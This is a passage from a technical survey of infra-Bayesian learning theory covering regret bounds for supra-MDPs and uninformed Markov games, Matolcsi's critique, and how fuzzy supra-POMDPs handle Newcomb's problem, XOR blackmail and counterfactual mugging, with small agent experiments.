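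A market that is accurate in this sense can still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is too high every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. This limits α to order √T.

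**Simplifying the hypotheses.** There are infinitely many supra-MDPs with given S, A and H, and a general transition set can take infinitely many numbers to describe. Appel and Kosoy replace each supra-MDP with a simpler surrogate. For each step and state, the surrogate recommends one action and asserts a single inequality about it:

E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c.

The distributions that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, meaning all the distributions on one side of a flat boundary. The surrogate does not constrain the outcomes of any other action. It can be built by backward induction, with the optimal action as the recommended one, f as the value of the next state, and c as the value of the current state. In the tiger example, the recommended action for the first year would be management, and the constraint would be that this year's loss plus the expected later loss is at most 0.508. If the original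 model is true, this bound also holds, and an agent that achieves the surrogate's guarantee also achieves the original's.

For the surrogates, the coefficient is at most of order √(HSA) · ε, and β is of order HS² apart from logarithms. Multiplying by T and substituting ε = √(β/T) gives

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H√(S³AT).

This bound assumes that Nature can always keep the expected remaining reward to at most 1. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so comparing the two bounds requires multiplying this one by H. It is then smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, so Tian and colleagues' older algorithm remains the practical choice for most problems.

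For supra-bandits whose credal sets satisfy linear equations, Kosoy's algorithm has regret Õ(Z²(1/sine + 1)R√(WT)) over T rounds, where Z and W are the dimensions of the hypothesis and equation spaces, and R and "sine" describe the geometry of the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy reduced the Z² factor to Z, which matches the dependence on dimension in ordinary linear bandits.

There has been little experimental work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for problems with a single state. The agent stores and updates only the corners of its sets of hypotheses. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, as one would expect of an agent that optimises for the worst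 case. The experiment doesn't show how such an agent would perform with many states.

### Opponents that move at the same time

Two papers from 2026 study Tian and colleagues' setting further. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues observed that the T^(2/3) bound does not depend on how difficult the opponent is. An opponent that never changes its policy makes the game a fixed MDP, for which √T regret had long been achievable. They proposed a stronger benchmark, the minimax value of a game in which the opponent may use, at each state, only the policies it played there. Against a fixed opponent, this equals the value of the best response.

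Their algorithm achieves regret of order min(√T + (CT)^(1/3), √(LT)) in T, up to logarithms. C measures how far the opponent's choices stray from a fixed minimax policy, and L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. The algorithm does not need C or L as input. It monitors a bound on its own regret and restarts when the bound grows too large for its current assumptions. If the opponent switches three times in a million episodes, L is 4 and the regret bound is of order 2√T. If C is proportional to T and the opponent switches often, the regret bound is again of order T^(2/3).

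In November, the same four researchers removed that worst case in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves a regret bound of Õ(H^(3/2) · S√(AT)) against the stronger benchmark, whatever the opponent does between episodes. It also proves that the February paper's base algorithm, with a fixed restart schedule, has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3).

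They explain the difficulty with a two-step game. Suppose a second-step state has zero loss for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 for the remaining 10,000. A running average of the losses never exceeds 0.01. The first-step learner relies on this average, so over the last 10,000 episodes it registers a total loss of at most 100 when the real loss is 10,000. Frequent restarts would shorten the delay in detecting the change, but the agent would then have to keep relearning which actions are slightly better.

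The November algorithm maintains a collection of tables, each of which predicts the future loss from every state. It learns across episodes which tables to rely on, and combines their policies differently at each state so that the predictions stay consistent with the loss of the policy it plays. The number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. A two-step game with three possible second-step states and 1,000 episodes requires about a billion tables. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the algorithm, its analysis and the lower bound.

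The paper calls this the first worst-case √T guarantee for such games. It cites Appel and Kosoy but explains that their result does not carry over, because their opponent sees the learner's action before moving, which lowers the benchmark. In matching pennies, for example, a player can win half the time against an opponent who moves simultaneously, but never against one who sees the player's coin first. For supra-MDPs, where Nature does see the action, Appel and Kosoy's √T bound came first. The November result also applies to supra-MDPs if Nature's move is a list of replies, but only for copolicies that ignore earlier events within the episode.

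The papers also differ in notation, since S is the number of states across all steps in Liu and colleagues' paper but the number at a single step in the other two. In the table, S is the number of states at each step, and rewards or losses are at most 1 per step. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Source | Regret bound | Smaller than the first bound when | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
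| Tian and colleagues | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | – | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | H²√(S³AT) | T > S⁷A | No |
| Liu and colleagues, November | H^(5/2) · S√(AT) | T > H³S⁴A | No |

With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the last threshold is 5 million episodes. The November bound is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's whenever the number of states per step exceeds the number of steps.

In their November paper, Liu and colleagues still listed finding an efficient algorithm with √T regret as an open problem. The obstacle is that the learner can't see the opponent's moves. When it can, efficient algorithms with √T regret exist, and Tian and colleagues give one whose regret bound grows with the number of moves available to the opponent.

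### What low regret leaves open

All these bounds compare the agent's performance with what some true hypothesis guarantees. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi asked what the bounds imply about an agent's behaviour in general environments and judged the guarantees "pretty weak".

In one of Matolcsi's examples, an agent observes a bit at each step, and all its hypotheses are supra-bandits. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 gives the agent a loss of 1 and a 0 gives no loss, and that one of its two actions adds a loss of 0.1 with no benefit. The agent takes this action as long as the bits strictly alternate, and never again after the first deviation. If the bits always alternate, it loses an extra 0.1 at every step forever. Yet its regret is low on every hypothesis, because Nature could produce a long alternating sequence only if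 it had almost complete control over the bits, and it would then do more harm by sending a 1 every time.

A richer class of hypotheses rules out some of these failures. Suppose the bits are 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by any square above 1) and 0 elsewhere, and the agent has a similar weakness for this sequence. About 61% of the bits are then 1. Add the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, with no constraint on the rest. Under this hypothesis, Nature can make at most 67% of the bits 1, for an average loss of 0.67, but the square-free sequence causes a loss of 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.71. The agent's policy therefore has substantial regret on the new hypothesis, and an agent that learns the class cannot follow that policy. A rough description of the sequence is enough here, whereas an ordinary learner would need a hypothesis that predicts the sequence itself.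 Matolcsi saw this as a real improvement, but doubted that anyone could specify a class that is both rich enough for the real world and small enough for an agent to use.

Matolcsi also imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, the regret bound no longer prevents it from touching the stove again. A commenter argued that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy of some plausible hypothesis, and would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so, but conceded that the regret bound alone does not rule out the behaviour. The commenter suggested a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal under small amounts of noise, but then noticed that two hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. The exchange ended with the suggestion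 that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to keep testing the stove. Matolcsi's objection therefore remains a valid criticism of what theorists have proved, though it does not show that practical algorithms would behave this way. The later regret bounds do not answer it, since they improve the rate of learning but keep the same kind of benchmark.

### Learning without resets

Episodes protect the agent from its mistakes, because the world resets after H steps. Without them, some problems are unlearnable. Matolcsi gives the standard example of two environments in which the first action sends the agent permanently to Heaven or to Hell. The environments differ only in which action leads where. No policy does well in both, because the agent can find out which one it is in only by taking that irreversible first action. Credal sets do not help, since ordinary environments are a special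 case of infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

The usual solution is to assume that mistakes are reversible. A finite crisp supra-POMDP is "communicating" if, from any state, the agent has a policy that eventually reaches any other state with probability 1, whatever Nature does. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's that any class of communicating models is learnable, meaning that some family of policies has vanishing regret on each model as the discount γ approaches 1. The theorem therefore also applies to supra-MDPs, but it does not give a rate at which regret vanishes. The tiger model is not communicating, because no policy brings back an extinct population.

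Ordinary MDPs need similar assumptions. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, a 2026 paper on the single-distribution case, describes a measure of regret that avoids them by comparing the agent's performance with what is achievable from the states it visits. However, an agent that enters Hell incurs no further regret by this measure.

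## What happens when a predictor foresees the agent's policy?

The environments described so far respond only to the agent's actions. In a Newcombian problem, the probabilities of the observations also depend on the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Usually this is because someone has predicted the policy.

The original case is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both it and a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega, put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is 99% accurate and the boxes are already sealed when the agent enters the room, so the choice cannot change their contents. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends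 two-boxing. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world, and recommends one-boxing because one-boxers usually find the million.

In the fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb models such problems with fuzzy supra-POMDPs. The hidden state stores the prediction, and any history that contradicts the prediction has probability zero.

### Contradictions as missing probability

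A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ : X → [0,1] whose values add up to at most 1. It is like a probability distribution, except that some of the probability may be missing. In the zero contribution, all of it is missing. Gelb interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction.

A supracontribution is a set of contributions that contains zero and is closed, convex and downward closed. "Downward closed" means that lowering some of the values of a member always gives another member. The expected loss is again the worst case:

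E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) L(x).

Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of zero. Losses are never negative, so this is the best outcome for the agent, and Nature gains nothing by causing it. The members that downward closure adds never raise the maximum, so closing any credal set downward gives a supracontribution with the same worst-case losses.

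"Fuzzy" refers to degrees of membership. An ordinary distribution θ belongs to Θ to degree p, where p is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which pθ lies in Θ.

A fuzzy supra-POMDP has the same structure as a crisp one, but its starting set Θ₀ and its transition sets T(s,a) are supracontributions. A copolicy picks a contribution from the relevant set at each step. If T(s,a) contains only the zero contribution, the history stops there and adds no loss.

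Now take a Newcombian problem ν that lasts H steps. Given a policy and the observations so far, ν returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Gelb's supra-POMDP for the repeated problem, M_ν, has states that consist of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the episode. It works as follows:

- At the start of an episode, Nature chooses the predicted policy, with no restriction.
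- If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, ν supplies the next observation for the predicted policy, and the prediction stays the same.
- If the action contradicts the prediction, the transition set contains only zero.
- When the episode ends, Nature chooses a new prediction for the next one.

In Newcomb's problem, Nature maximizes the agent's loss by predicting correctly, because a history in which the agent's action contradicts the prediction is discarded and counts as zero loss. Predicting two-boxing and leaving the box empty would therefore not increase a one-boxer's loss. A one-boxer is guaranteed $1 million and a two-boxer gets $1,000, so the minimax policy is to one-box.

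Earlier versions of the theory sent contradictory histories to an imaginary state of infinite reward, called Nirvana. Kosoy points out that supracontributions make Nirvana unnecessary, because the transition probabilities can all be zero.

### XOR blackmail and other cases

In Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction removes all of the probability. XOR blackmail shows what happens when it removes only some. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

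- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

Let a loss of $1 million count as 1 and a loss of $1,000 as 0.001. If the blackmailer predicts payment, the letter arrives when there are no termites, which has probability 0.99. If the blackmailer predicts refusal, the letter arrives when there are termites, which has probability 0.01. The agent can contradict the prediction only if the letter arrives.

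| Agent's policy | Nature predicts payment | Nature predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (the other 0.01 vanishes) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (the other 0.99 vanishes) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent refuses to pay. Its policy has no effect on the termites, and a policy of paying costs an extra $990 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because an agent that pays after receiving the letter can be sure it has no termites.

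In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads, since paying then only loses money. If gaining $10,000 counts as a loss of 0 and losing $100 as a loss of 1, ending up with nothing is a loss of about 0.99. The worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for an agent that pays and about 0.99 for one that refuses, so the minimax agent pays. Unlike evidential decision theory, it evaluates the whole policy before the coin lands.

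Newcomb's problem also has versions in which both boxes are transparent. In the "empty-box" version, Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the large box is empty and two-box if it is full. The agent then always finds it full and leaves with $1,001,000. In the "full-box" version, Omega fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

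| Problem | Best policy | Causal | Evidential | Minimax in M_ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent, empty-box | One-box if empty, two-box if full | Two-box | Undefined | One-box if empty, two-box if full |
| Transparent, full-box | One-box if full | Two-box | Undefined | Two-box if empty, either if full |

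"Undefined" means that evidential decision theory would have to condition on an event of probability zero, such as one-boxing after seeing an empty box in the empty-box version.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy or prediction of its decision procedure. This theory gives the best answer in every row. Gelb regards the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation to it, with the advantage that a learning agent can run the approximation as code.

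### An empty box that costs Nature nothing

The minimax agent fails in the full-box version. A policy of one-boxing on seeing a full box would earn $1 million from a perfect predictor. In M_ν, however, Nature can predict that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box. Omega then leaves the box empty. Because the agent never sees a full box, it cannot contradict the prediction, and no probability vanishes.

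Nature can leave the box empty whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent expects an empty box. It takes both boxes to get the $1,000, and is indifferent about what it would do if the box were full.

Pseudocausality rules out such cases. A Newcombian problem ν is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal whenever all the outcomes that can occur under π are consistent with π*. In other words, every suboptimal policy differs from π* in at least one situation that can arise under the suboptimal policy.

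In the full-box version, let π* be "two-box if empty, one-box if full" and let π be "two-box in either case". Under π, the box is always empty and the agent takes both boxes, as it would under π* if the box were empty. Every outcome of π is therefore consistent with π*, but π earns $1,000 and π* earns $1 million, so π* fails the test. The other optimal policy, which one-boxes in either case, fails in the same way when compared with "one-box if empty, two-box if full".

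XOR blackmail passes the test because an agent whose policy is to pay receives the letter 99% of the time and then pays, which is inconsistent with the optimal policy of refusing.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

A little noise restores pseudocausality in the full-box version. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. Then a two-boxer sometimes sees a full box and takes both, which is inconsistent with a one-boxing policy.

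In a single episode, the noise isn't enough to change the agent's decision. Suppose the loss is 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, and ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the agent one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. If Nature misrepresents it as a two-boxer, the box is empty with probability 0.99 and the loss is 0.999. With probability 0.01 the box is full, the agent one-boxes and the history vanishes. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes.

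Over many episodes, Nature pays for misrepresenting the agent. Each time it does so, only 99% of the remaining probability survives, and the losses from all episodes, earlier ones included, count only in the histories that survive to the end. If Nature misrepresents the one-boxer in m of n episodes, the mean loss is

(1 − ε)^m · [0.999m + 0.001(n − m)] / n.

With n = 500, this is largest when m is near 100, where about 37% of the probability remains and the one-boxer's worst-case mean loss is about 0.073. An agent that always two-boxes still has a worst-case mean loss of 0.989, since Nature can describe it correctly without losing any probability. With 5,000 episodes, the one-boxer's worst-case mean loss falls to about 0.008, close to its loss of 0.001 in the real problem.

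A more accurate predictor makes this slower. The part of the worst-case loss that comes from misrepresentation is roughly 0.37/(εn) once εn is well above 1, so an agent facing a predictor with an error rate of one in a million would need millions of episodes to benefit much in the model. This is consistent with the failure at ε = 0, where no number of episodes is enough.

### The theorem

Gelb proves a general version of this result. Let ν be a pseudocausal problem, repeated forever, with losses discounted by a factor of γ from one episode to the next. As γ approaches 1, the minimax loss of M_ν converges to the optimal loss of ν. Any family of policies, one for each γ, that becomes optimal for M_ν in this limit also becomes optimal for ν.

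The first half of the proof uses the fact that Nature can always predict correctly. A policy's worst-case loss in M_ν is therefore at least its loss in the real problem, so the minimax loss is at least L*, the optimal loss per episode in ν.

For the other half, suppose the agent plays π* in every episode. If a prediction never conflicts with π*, then everything that can happen under the predicted policy is consistent with π*. The predicted policy is then also optimal by pseudocausality, so the agent loses no more than L*. Any harmful prediction, meaning one that would make the agent lose more than L*, must therefore conflict with π* with positive probability. Only finitely many predictions are relevant, so some number c below 1 exists such that each harmful prediction leaves at most a fraction c of the probability. In the noisy game, c = 0.99.

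If Nature makes m harmful predictions, the total loss is at most c^m, because no more probability than that survives. It is also at most

1 − γ^m + γ^m L*,

which is the loss if the first m episodes go as badly as possible and the rest cost L*. When m is large, the first bound is small. When m is small, the second is close to L*, because a few episodes hardly matter when γ is near 1. For c = 0.99, L* = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, the smaller of the two never exceeds about 0.034, whatever m is. In the limit the excess over L* disappears.

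The claim about policies follows from the two halves, because a policy's real loss is at most its worst-case loss in M_ν, and that worst-case loss converges to L*.

### Learning with hidden states

The theorem describes the best policy for an agent that already knows M_ν. It also implies that if a learning agent has M_ν among its hypotheses and has low regret on it, the agent's average loss in the real problem must approach the optimum. The regret bounds for supra-MDPs don't show that an efficient algorithm can achieve such low regret, because they assume that the agent sees the state, and the state here includes a prediction that the agent never observes.

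Matolcsi's mostly critical 2023 review of infra-Bayesianism found few concrete results in the theory but counted its handling of Newcomb-like problems as a success. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the modeller stipulates that contradictory histories don't count and then gets the answer this stipulation was designed to produce. The commenter saw this as no better than crossing out the contradictory cases by hand.

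Kosoy replied that the important question is what a learning agent does. Causal and evidential decision theory assume the agent already knows how the world works, in a convenient form. The commenter is right that crossing out cases gives the same result for a single problem with known rules. The construction becomes more useful when the agent does not know which problem it faces, because M_ν can then be one of many hypotheses, all subject to the same decision rule.

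This is also why Kosoy concentrates on repeated problems, since an agent needs some way to gather evidence. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box, because it keeps finding the million when it does. Kosoy says that such algorithms fail in repeated XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. In XOR blackmail, this is probably because payers always lose $1,000 after a letter and refusers always lose $1 million, so an agent that compares the results of its actions after a letter will learn to pay. It overlooks that paying brings far more letters. Aryal and colleagues cite a related result by Bell and coauthors, who show that agents that learn the value of each action may never converge to an optimal policy if the environment responds to the policy.

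One remedy is to treat each complete policy as an arm of a bandit and find the best by trial and error. Kosoy mentioned that a standard bandit algorithm, Exp3, would do this, but said that it fails to exploit regularities in the world, which is the goal. This approach is also impractical for all but the smallest problems. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, the agent must choose an action for each of 1,023 possible observation histories, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308.

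At the time of the exchange, Kosoy said that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for supra-POMDPs, but thought it very likely that one exists. Even planning is difficult when states are hidden. Finding the best policy in an ordinary POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Supra-POMDPs include ordinary POMDPs, so planning in them is at least as hard. Kosoy considers this difficulty unrelated to the philosophical questions that Newcomb's problem raises.

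In the same exchange, Kosoy leaned towards the view that we should not expect agents to succeed in problems that are not pseudocausal. Every decision theory has to set some problems aside as unfair, such as one that rewards agents only for choosing the alphabetically first option. Kosoy would count a problem as fair only if it is pseudocausal, because a learner who sees something impossible under a hypothesis must discard that hypothesis and can no longer follow its recommendations. The commenter expected more of learning agents, but Kosoy answered that there was "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there".

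Any such theorem would have to exclude trial and error over complete policies. If an agent commits to a policy before each round of the full-box game and Omega predicts that policy, the agent will soon notice that the box is full whenever it has committed to one-boxing on a full box. It has only four policies to compare, so it can learn the best one. Kosoy has since added that agents based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later variant of the theory, would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of this game.

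### A working agent for problems without states

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem and two bandit problems. The agent represents a hypothesis by pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Under each pair, a reward function f has the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the pairs. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected reward to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

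In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability α if the agent always one-boxes or always two-boxes. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this point and earned the optimal reward on both sides. However, it had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that used the same information to compare the expected reward of each policy would have made the same choices.

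In the first bandit problem, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It earns at most 0.3 less per step than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can earn 0.5 less. The classical agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of a badly chosen prior.

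In the second problem, the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better arm occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, but it uses an ordinary prior for which arm is better. The table compares this agent's median total regret with that of Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is again measured against the best policy for the true world.

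| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with an accurate prior in mostly risky worlds and did far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

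The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and a few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. None of the tests required the agent to learn about a hidden prediction, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent can learn a supra-POMDP in practice.
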